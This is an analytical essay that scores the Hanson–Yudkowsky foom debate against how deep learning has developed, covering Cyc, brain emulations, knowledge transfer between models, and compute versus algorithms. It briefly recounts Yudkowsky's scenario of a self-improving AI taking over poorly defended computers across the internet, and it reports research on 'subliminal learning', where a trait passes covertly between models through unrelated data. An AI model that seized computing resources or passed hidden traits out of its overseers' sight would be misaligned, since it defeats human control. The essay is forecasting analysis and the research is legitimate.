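# Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate against the record of deep learning

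## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about, and how did 1a3orn score them?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate is about how machine intelligence will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought a single AI would probably go from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, with no single project pulling far ahead.

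The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and most of the argument took place there between June and December 2008. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's term for smart machines building still smarter ones, would control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience began at 45 for and 40 against and ended at 32 for and 33 against. Hanson, who argued against, won by one vote, though both men lost supporters to the undecided. Hanson then wrote short essays on the subject in 2011 and 2013, and Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report in 2013. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts, the transcript and the later essays in a volume of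 about 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### One AI or the whole economy

On page 235 of the book, Yudkowsky defined foom as a fast and local increase in an AI's capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or even hours, not years. The resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

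His main argument for expecting this was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving its design. Human inventors have built better and better tools, but always with the same kind of brain. But if a programmer asks an AI to improve the method it uses to store and retrieve memories, the AI can install the new method and bring a better mind to the next problem. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes your total income compound instead of growing in a straight line. He also thought the change could be abrupt, as in a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction takes off once each neutron leads on average to slightly more than one new neutron instead of slightly fewer. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he had in mind, in which a small team finds a few deep insights and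 builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI makes the remaining improvements.

Hanson agreed that growth could suddenly become much faster, but he disputed that the gains would be "local". He counted three earlier jumps in growth (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry) and thought a fourth might cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. By his account, the gains had spread more widely each time. Humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh, an early home of industry, did not take over the world. He attributed this trend to information leaking more easily and people sharing more standards. He also argued that useful innovation consists mostly of many small improvements by many people, which leaves little room for a team in a basement to outrun everyone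 else.

In Hanson's alternative, as Yudkowsky summarised it on page 276, many AIs, each good at particular things, trade knowledge and skills, and the whole system of AIs, owners and firms improves itself. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a straw man, but Hanson described much the same view at Jane Street, saying that growth could become much faster "with the entire world economy working together". In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Someone could hold either estimate for a long time without seeing evidence that refuted it.

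### The surprise test

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong writer who posts as 1a3orn scored the two men's incidental predictions about which kinds of AI would work and what would drive progress, because these were easier to check. Scoring a public figure's record invites cherry-picking, and the result means little without someone to compare with. Using only the 2013 book helped with both problems, because it fixed the pool of statements in advance and supplied a rival forecaster to compare with on every topic.

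1a3orn took from that pool only predictions on which strong evidence had emerged in the roughly fifteen years since 2008, and mostly those stated more than once in the text. 1a3orn thought the most likely mistake was missing a major statement, having only skimmed some parts of the book, and asked readers to report omissions with quotations and page numbers.

The scoring rule appears in an aside on the first prediction. The point goes to the person whose view would have left a believer less surprised by what happened. 1a3orn attached no numbers to it, but the comparison is what statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

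P(evidence | Yudkowsky's view) / P(evidence | Hanson's view)

The numerator is the probability that a believer in Yudkowsky's view would have assigned beforehand to the actual outcome, and the denominator is the same probability for a believer in Hanson's. A ratio above 1 favours Yudkowsky, a ratio below 1 favours Hanson, and a ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly distinguishes the two views.

Cyc is a hand-built database of facts that Hanson admired and Yudkowsky scorned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2008 a follower of Yudkowsky would have given a 90% chance that the leading AI systems fifteen years later would use nothing from Cyc, and a follower of Hanson would have given 30%. Given that outcome, a judge who began with even odds between the two views of Cyc should now favour Yudkowsky's by 0.9 / 0.3, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. We can also measure surprise in bits, as minus the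 base-2 logarithm of the probability. Yudkowsky's follower is surprised by about 0.15 bits and Hanson's by about 1.74. Hanson used this unit himself in the debate. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half to his historical growth pattern breaking down, and remarked that a break would therefore surprise him by only one or two bits.

The scorer has to guess figures such as the 90% and the 30%, because the debate contains competing forecasts but few probabilities. When Yudkowsky posted a list of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions in 2008, Hanson commented (page 224) that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. A year before 1a3orn's post, the LessWrong commenter Zack M. Davis objected to this kind of exercise in the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* by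 Jotto999 (2022). Davis called it too subjective, arguing that explaining afterwards why your view was "less surprised" is hardly more difficult than rationalising the view in the first place. That objection is strongest where the two men hedged or talked past each other, and much weaker where one of them predicted a specific outcome that didn't happen.

1a3orn phrased each of the seven predictions as a claim that Yudkowsky affirms and Hanson denies. In the table, "content" means what a mind has learned or been given, such as facts and skills; "architecture" means its general design; and "compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

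| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would affirm it | How hard to call | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to machine intelligence | Easy | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI comes before whole brain emulations | Easy | Yudkowsky, but a small update |
| AIs won't be able to exchange content easily | Easy | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help another much | Easy | Hanson, clearly |
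| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Easy | Hanson, clearly |
| Human content is unimportant compared with the right architecture | Hard | Open; leans to Hanson if language models are a better guide to general AI than game-playing programs |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Hard | Yudkowsky probably never made the claim; the winner depends on how one reads the text |

That makes three easy wins for Hanson and two for Yudkowsky, and 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better. 1a3orn acknowledged that giving Cyc a lot of weight could make the two even, but thought compute deserved somewhat more weight than Cyc.

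The count of three slightly overstates Hanson's record. Whether AIs can pass on what they know and whether they can pass on improvements to how they work are nearly the same question, and each man based both answers on whether he expected AI designs to converge. Yudkowsky wrote that the "same sort of barriers" would apply to both, and 1a3orn says that the second issue mirrors the first. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each new piece of evidence is judged given the earlier ones. A follower of Yudkowsky who already knows that designs converged and that content moves between systems would not be very surprised to learn that improvements move too, so the ratio for that evidence should be close to 1. With this adjustment, Hanson and Yudkowsky have about two easy calls each.

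### Cyc

Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter knowledge by hand. According to Ernest Davis's *Evaluating CYC* (2016), they began with the knowledge in 400 sample articles. The database records that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineer with a relation meaning "works as". An inference engine then combines such facts into long proofs.

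Before Cyc, Lenat had worked on Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. He concluded that its progress had petered out because it knew too little. Hanson found this persuasive, and reasoned that if architecture is overrated, a sudden takeoff driven by better architecture is less plausible. In a post called "I Heart Cyc" he praised the database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He granted that other architectures might well work better. But if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, he wrote, "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge", translated into whatever form they needed.

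Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple sets of axioms, and he called the rest "bogus". Hanson answered that this was a bad test, because scrambling all the words a person hears and speaks would also wreck that person's ability to converse. Yudkowsky then argued that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson left the matter open at the end of the printed exchange. He thought that researchers who can only build weak systems might do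 well to start with encyclopedia questions, but he allowed that some other skill could be a better place to begin.

By 2011 Hanson had become less confident in Cyc, but he continued to think a lack of content was holding AI back. At Jane Street he still called Cyc impressive but conceded that it apparently didn't contain enough. Yudkowsky said that its promise had "been incrementally more and more falsified". In an essay a few days later, Hanson wrote that Cyc might lack enough content, "or perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format" (page 497 of the book; 1a3orn's post gives 496).

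Cyc's database kept growing, reaching about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Lenat had predicted that once Cyc held enough hand-entered knowledge, it would start to learn by reading ordinary text. It never did, and Liu writes in *Cyc* that after forty years there is "no evidence of its general intelligence". Meanwhile, other people built large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of ordinary writing and, as 1a3orn notes, need nothing from Cyc.

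1a3orn did not use a sharper piece of evidence, a forecast Hanson made in the comments under his Cyc post. Hanson wrote that systems able to read and use Cyc "should be feasible well before" systems able to do the same with random human writings. The 2013 book prints only four comments from that thread and omits this one, so a scorer who relied only on the book would miss it. Zack M. Davis quoted it in 2022 and judged that language models had pretty clearly falsified it. The forecast is about as testable as anything in the debate because, unlike the word "promising", it puts two events in order, and they happened in the opposite order.

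Cyc still has some points in its favor. 1a3orn notes that the company behind it appeared to have customers in 2023, and that people can audit Cyc's conclusions in a way they cannot audit a neural network's. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource reminiscent of Cyc persists in the field. But wanting such a resource is weak evidence that it leads to general intelligence, so the verdict for Yudkowsky looks safe. That verdict covers only knowledge that people type in by hand. Hanson does better on the separate question of whether human knowledge matters in some other form.

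### AI before brain emulations

A whole brain emulation, or "em", is a scanned human brain run as software. Hanson, who later wrote a book about ems, thought in 2008 that they were modestly more likely to arrive before AI than after it, while Yudkowsky thought AI would probably come first. The order has some bearing on foom. Hanson argued at Jane Street that if several teams can emulate brains at about the same cost, the economy grows faster but no team gains a special advantage. That outcome matches his picture of the future, not Yudkowsky's.

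1a3orn gave the point to Yudkowsky, since AI seemed well on its way in 2023 and ems as distant as in 2008, but called it a small update. It was small because neither man had made a confident forecast. Yudkowsky's position on the date of AI was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" In 2013 he reported that his median estimate was forty-five years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate, and that both of them had very broad ranges. Hanson favoured ems only slightly. Fifteen years in which AI advanced and ems did not would therefore have surprised neither side. To use invented numbers again, a follower of Yudkowsky might have given such a stretch a 40% chance and a follower of Hanson 30%. That ratio of 1.33 would move an even-handed judge's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 57%.

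The em half of Hanson's forecast is not due yet. He expected emulation to take "about two to six decades" from 2008, or until sometime between 2028 and 2068. Neuroscientists have made progress, though from a very low base. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of its activity. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample. An emulation would also need a model of how each cell behaves, which a wiring diagram does not supply. As of December 2026 nobody has run a scanned human brain as software, and nothing published suggests that anyone is close.

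Hanson was wrong about the speed of AI. He expected ems to come first, partly because he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades off. In a 2022 comment under Jotto999's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano went back to some of the expert opinions behind a later Hanson estimate of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and Melanie Mitchell had answered 5% in twenty years for reasoning by analogy. Christiano gave OpenAI's language model of the day ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used in her own research, and it got nine right.

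Ten puzzles are a small sample, but AI has advanced much further since, and ems have not come visibly nearer. A follower of Hanson should be more surprised at the end of 2026 than in 2023, so this prediction now deserves more weight than 1a3orn gave it. Strictly, the prediction remains unresolved until either AI or ems arrive. Christiano also said in 2022 that it was unresolved, adding that "the writing is on the wall". In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought ems were "pretty unlikely" to come first.

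## Can AI systems pass on what they learn and how they improve?

A small lead can compound into a large one if each AI system has to learn everything for itself, but if what one system learns soon reaches the others, growth is shared and no system gets far ahead. In November 2008 Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best of several competitors will beat the rest, including how much information leaks between them and how many standards they share. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added that the more the competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary. (The exchange is on pages 12 to 17 of Hanson and Yudkowsky.) They disagreed about how different AI systems would be from each other, and whether even similar systems could share much.

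### The apple and the steam car

Yudkowsky argued that trading content between AI systems would be very hard. Someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of past games, but couldn't buy ready-made chess understanding to plug into it. The designs he saw at conferences on general AI had so little in common that even creating a language for them to exchange facts would take "an immense amount of work".

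Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned even if their designs were identical. Suppose two AIs running the same code each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could match their concepts by looking at the same apple together, but they would have to build a common vocabulary this way, one concept at a time. He expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and to get easier again only past a "hump" that they might not reach before takeoff. He also thought cheap computing would weaken the incentive to share, because each AI could learn from the raw data itself.

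He reasoned the same way about improvements. An AI can easily change its own code, he thought, but it can't easily sell the change to an AI "written on different source code". He allowed that programmers might deliberately build a "code-clade", a family of AIs that share code and can trade content. A few abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform, might also be worth selling. But any AI that could understand and install such an algorithm could already do AI theory, and he expected takeoff to begin before there were many such AIs.

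Hanson answered three days later that almost every new technology starts in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converges. His examples of styles that lost out included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He argued that people learn what works, and that popular designs get locked in because people benefit from using what everyone else uses. He thought the visionaries at Yudkowsky's conferences were a poor guide, since commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups whose members can build on each other's improvements.

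This was a good answer to the argument from diverse designs but a weaker one to the apple argument, which applies even when the designs are the same.

### Reusing trained networks

AI designs have converged, and most large models now use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, whether they handle text, images or speech. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn counted this convergence as a success for Hanson, and added that people now move content between AI systems all the time. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with a copy of the weights also has the content. Developers routinely use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, as the starting point for other tasks.

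The ready-made content that Yudkowsky found missing in 2008 is now easy to get. The download site Hugging Face passed one million models in September 2024, many of them adaptations of a few widely used originals.

One commenter on 1a3orn's post still sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because "we mostly just retrain AI systems without reusing anything". The commenter thought so much waste should be very surprising on Hanson's view. That is a fair description of how laboratories build their largest language models. When they change the design or make the network bigger, the old weights usually no longer fit, so they start again from random numbers. But other developers build many products by adapting an existing model. A new model can also learn a good deal from an old one without using its weights. Google, for example, trained the smaller models in its 2024 Gemma 2 family to match a larger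 model's predictions.

Retraining from scratch also counts against a very fast foom. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the estimate that a leading system takes about three months to train. If the first AI that can do all AI research also takes three months, simple models suggest that runaway progress from better software is unlikely to finish within ten months. That pace becomes much more plausible if training takes a month or less by then, and improvements that need no retraining might also speed up progress. In Yudkowsky's picture, an AI installs a better memory system and keeps everything it knew. If every major redesign means retraining, an AI can't pass its content directly even to its own successor. The commenter's evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's position on sharing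 but weakens his case for a fast foom.

### Exchanging knowledge between trained models

Copying weights lets people reuse one trained network, but it doesn't combine what two networks have separately learned. 1a3orn's critics had a stronger case about combining knowledge. 1a3orn's example was a pair of diffusion models, a type of image generator, fine-tuned (trained further) in different ways from the same original. Averaging their weights gives a network that sensibly blends the two. A commenter replied that this worked only for diffusion models, and that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible", apart from training one on the other's outputs. Another commenter, cfoster0, responded by citing papers on averaging the weights of language models and other kinds of image network, and named distillation and stitching as two further methods.

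To merge networks by averaging, developers copy a trained network, train the copies separately, and take the mean of each weight:

merged weight = (weight in copy A + weight in copy B) / 2

In *Model soups* (2022), one of the papers cfoster0 linked, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier many times with different settings, then averaged the copies that improved the mixture. The averaged model labelled 90.94% of ImageNet test images correctly, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the best single copy. But all the copies had learned the same task, so merging them added very little new knowledge.

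Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reported a more telling result in 2024. They merged a Japanese language model with two models trained to do mathematics in English, using an automatic search to decide how much of each to use. On school mathematics problems written in Japanese, the Japanese model scored about 10%, the mathematics models scored 18% and 30%, and the merged model scored 52%.

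All three models descended from Mistral 7B, and that shared origin is important. cfoster0 had said that averaging language models works only if they share a "common initialization + early training trajectory", meaning the same starting weights and the same first stretch of training. For example, training a tiny network with two internal units might make the first respond to cats and the second to dogs. In a network trained from different random numbers, those roles might be reversed. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them makes each unit respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the merged network can't tell the animals apart. Copies of one network mostly avoid this because their units start out in the same places.

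Yudkowsky's apple argument is therefore almost literally true of the weights of separately trained networks, and his exception for a code-clade fits the cases where averaging succeeds. The commenter who had called exchange nearly impossible described the need for a shared start as "a pretty huge obstacle" that would rule out sharing among the vast majority of large language models, which seems right for averaging.

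Distillation avoids the obstacle by copying behaviour. One model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and another, the student, trains on those answers, adjusting its weights until it tends to give similar ones. In a richer version, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. The two networks can differ in size and design.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained several other companies' models on those examples. One of them, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, roughly as it had trained R1, the model scored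 47%. Training on R1's examples took less computing and worked better. Yudkowsky had expected the opposite, that it would be easier for an AI to take the data and do the learning on its own.

The question for foom is whether others can catch up with a leader, and distillation helps them do so. Although the student still has to learn from the teacher's answers, as it would from Yudkowsky's database of chess games, these answers contain worked solutions from a system that already has the skill. Distillation is limited because someone has to think of questions that draw out what the teacher knows, get access to its answers, and pay for the extra training.

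The other method cfoster0 mentioned, stitching, leaves the original weights unchanged, or "frozen". A neural network represents each word or piece of an image as a long list of numbers. Developers train only an added connection between two networks, which learns to convert one network's numbers into a form the other can use. DeepMind built Flamingo this way in 2022, joining a frozen vision network to a frozen language model with 70 billion weights. Given 32 examples of each task, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 image and video tests. The connection was itself large, with about 10 billion weights.

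Joining a vision network to a language model gives the language model an ability it lacks. One commenter suggested that few people had joined language models to each other because most of them train on much the same text and so have little to gain. The commenter expected that people could train one model on code and another on other text, then join them. Within a year, in January 2024, Rachit Bansal and colleagues at Google did something close to this. They connected a general language model to a smaller one that specialised in code, again training only the connection. On code tasks the pair did 40% better, in relative terms, than the general model alone, and about as well as a general model given further training on code.

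*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that small and large language models represent things in similar ways. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features, on a small model and moved it to a larger one. This could halve the compute needed to train such a tool for the larger model, though it didn't reduce the compute needed for the larger model itself. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a way to pass internal activity in both directions between frozen networks, so that one takes on the other's behaviour. In October 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues had language models send each other their stored internal states instead of text. Accuracy was about 3 to 5% higher than with text and answers came about twice as fast, but each pair of models needed its own trained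 translator.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass a preference to a near-copy through seemingly unrelated data, which they called "subliminal learning". They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, another copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The preference generally didn't pass between models with different base models, because the student had to start from much the same weights as the teacher to pick it up.

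Even between copies, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA, which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A and B are narrow matrices, the rank r sets how narrow they are, and α scales the correction. Nief and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the share of the trained model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instructions used in training. The effect faded at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they adjusted all the weights. They could not run the same check on OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team had found the effect most reliably,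 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. In any case, a channel this unreliable would be a poor way for AIs to trade knowledge.

1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" on exchanging content, which is right about reuse by people but too strong for direct exchange between models. Yudkowsky was right that separately trained minds store their knowledge in incompatible forms, but he overestimated how much work it would take to translate between them or have one teach the other.

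### Do improvements spread?

On improvements, 1a3orn argued that a better transformer would help with speech recognition, language and images all at once. A commenter objected that this misunderstood what Yudkowsky meant by "source code". When a language model learns to think better, its weights change but its published design stays the same. On this reading, the weights are the source code, and a training step that improves one network is almost useless to another. The commenter therefore wrote that "one LLM figuring out how to reason better" was unlikely to make another think better.

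The commenter was right about the training step, but R1 is a fairly direct counterexample to the conclusion. R1 learned to reason better, and Qwen models did too after training on its answers, although nobody copied the changes in R1's weights. Treating weights as source code also weakens Yudkowsky's own argument that an AI could easily change itself but would find it hard to sell such changes to others. He was thinking of programs that an AI could read and rewrite. A neural network has no special ability to edit its own weights, and its makers improve it mainly by training it, as they would any other network.

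Research ideas have spread between laboratories too. Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, but did not explain how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its method. Laboratories now keep more secret, however. In 2023 OpenAI declined to reveal the size, design or training method of GPT-4. It later hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and this makes the model harder to distill.

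Yudkowsky forecast that improvements would "definitely stay put" if AI projects still had "completely incommensurable architectures". They don't, so strictly speaking events haven't refuted the forecast. But he clearly expected something like that condition to hold, and Hanson thought it wouldn't. Yudkowsky later acknowledged, on page 663 of the book, that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, though, as 1a3orn notes, he kept his overall position.

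Hanson deserves this point, but it is weaker evidence against foom than it may seem. Most sharing so far has gone through people, who read papers, change jobs and download weights, and it has taken months. DeepSeek was able to follow OpenAI in four months, but sharing at that speed would be far too slow to catch an AI that went from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or hours.

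## Did progress come from compute, new ideas or human knowledge?

How fast an AI could pull ahead depends on what it needs to improve. If it mainly needs better algorithms, an AI in a basement might find them overnight by thinking. If it needs much more compute, it has to rent, steal or build hardware, which takes longer and is easier to notice. It may also need much of what humanity has already learned.

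### Compute and algorithms

Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 628), though he couldn't rule out that some large agency would build the first advanced AI on a huge amount of hardware. In 2008 he suspected that someone could build a mind roughly as capable as a human's on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps even one from 1996, but he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". He thought that evolution hadn't designed the brain very cleverly, and that its neurons, which fire only about 100 times a second, must make it very inefficient.

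Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He gave new architecture "only small credit" for recent successes and expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from content and compute.

1a3orn's main evidence for Hanson was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of the deep learning boom. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet's main ingredients already existed, including backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. Its makers wrote their code to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Hanson's sentence describes this very well.

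In the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn put numbers on the years from 2012 to 2020. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, thanks to better algorithms. Over the same period, by an estimate 1a3orn used, the compute in each large training run doubled every six months. Eight years contain 16 doublings:

2^16 = 65,536

1a3orn wrote, more cautiously, that compute had grown more than 10,000-fold. The OpenAI figure covers only the seven years to 2019. At that rate, compute would have grown about 16,000-fold (2^14) over those years.

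These numbers measure different things. The 44-fold figure measures how much less compute a 2019 method needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. It leaves out anything new algorithms made possible that the old ones couldn't do with any practical amount of compute. The 65,000-fold figure measures growth in compute, but it doesn't measure how much the extra compute improved ability. The 44-fold figure also comes from a single image task. One commenter compared it to compressing the same picture with a series of better programs and calling the result a general improvement in software. Another noted that estimates for image recognition ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 factors of ten a year. Over eight years, that is anything from 6-fold to 100-million-fold, too wide a range to show whether algorithms improved faster than compute grew.

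Researchers often multiply gains in algorithmic efficiency by growth in compute to get "effective compute", a method that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. For the seven years to 2019, the 44-fold gain in efficiency amounts to about 5.5 doublings and the growth in compute to 14, so algorithms supplied 28% of the total, a substantial share but smaller than compute's.

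Hanson's sentence also needs correcting. He credited falling hardware costs, but 1a3orn guessed that the price of computation fell less than 44-fold between 2012 and 2020. If so, spending on each run must have risen more than 1,000-fold, and developers ran old methods more vigorously mainly because they were willing to pay for it.

Several commenters thought 1a3orn had given Hanson too much credit. One argued that the bottleneck was researchers' time, because thinking up experiments, writing the code and analysing the results took longer than running them. The commenter thought researchers in 2008 with the computers of 2023 might still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. But if someone had sent them the recipe for a small language model such as GPT-J, they could have had it working in under a year.

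That claim holds up fairly well. Training GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10^15 a second, so even running perfectly it would have needed about six months to train GPT-J and ten years to train GPT-3. The recipe would have been extremely valuable in 2008, but only to someone with one of the world's largest computers, not to someone working in a basement. 1a3orn agreed that the transformer paper would probably be the better thing to send back, and asked what important system had ever worked without a lot of compute.

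Another commenter pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. On this view, running the right program takes far less compute than finding it, which fits Yudkowsky's estimate about desktops. 1a3orn replied that the laptop models of 2023 were much worse than the best models, couldn't learn in a lasting way, and ran on 2023 hardware, not 2008 hardware. Small models have improved greatly since then. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam, despite taking about the same compute to train.

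The desktop estimate is a claim about what is possible, so failing to build such a mind doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky later said that the field relied on huge compute because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right, but that doesn't make his forecast correct, because he was forecasting what researchers with those limitations would do.

Yudkowsky did understand that more compute helps. In a 2008 post, he imagined a slowly improving AI taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. He wrote that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times faster, but that this could be enough to start runaway growth. However, he underestimated how much compute people would need before AI became good at anything general.

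### Algorithms that need scale

Recent research suggests that we can't fully separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain from a new algorithm vary with the amount of compute, C. They defined the gain f(C) so that:

performance of the new method with compute C / f(C) = performance of the old method with compute C

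Earlier researchers had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain (a 10-fold gain means needing a tenth of the compute). They then compared the transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

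Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early transformer. Developers gained another 3.7-fold by striking a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, and 2.6-fold from everything else the team counted:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by modern standards, the whole decade of better algorithms might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement Gundlach and colleagues allow for hardware over ten years. A team in a basement would therefore have gained little from the transformer. It also might not have recognised a good idea, because some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them with a lot of compute.

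This counts against the basement scenario, but it doesn't entirely favour Hanson. If new ideas are worth more to whoever has the most compute, the leader gains more from each published discovery than its rivals do. The numbers are also uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the team had to extrapolate across five or more orders of magnitude.

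Data on real models support Hanson more directly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90% of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Compute among the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

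The commenter who stressed researchers' time had argued that, if Hanson were right, whoever could spend the most on chips would control the best models. But in 2023 it seemed that any technology company with the right experts could find enough money to come close to matching them. The findings of Mertens and colleagues help explain both views. Expertise mattered much more below the top, where the main developers cut the compute needed for a modest score 50-fold. At the very top, Mertens and colleagues think no firm is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. But their compute figures, calculated from each model's size and the amount of text it trained on, leave out most of the later training that produces reasoning models.

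The balance may have moved towards Yudkowsky since 2020. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data together now cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold, while compute in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, divides the history differently from 1a3orn. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026.

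Hanson still deserves the point on compute. By 2023 every leading system used more of it than a follower of Yudkowsky had reason to think necessary. That would have surprised a follower of Hanson much less, even if the cost came as a shock.

### A few insights or thousands

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers needed "about ten more insights", definitely not one and not a thousand. He got this number by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asking how many ideas as big as Judea Pearl's account of causality were still missing. A few minutes later he said one or two architectural insights might be enough for an AI to outcompete the world. Hanson had argued in 2008 that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

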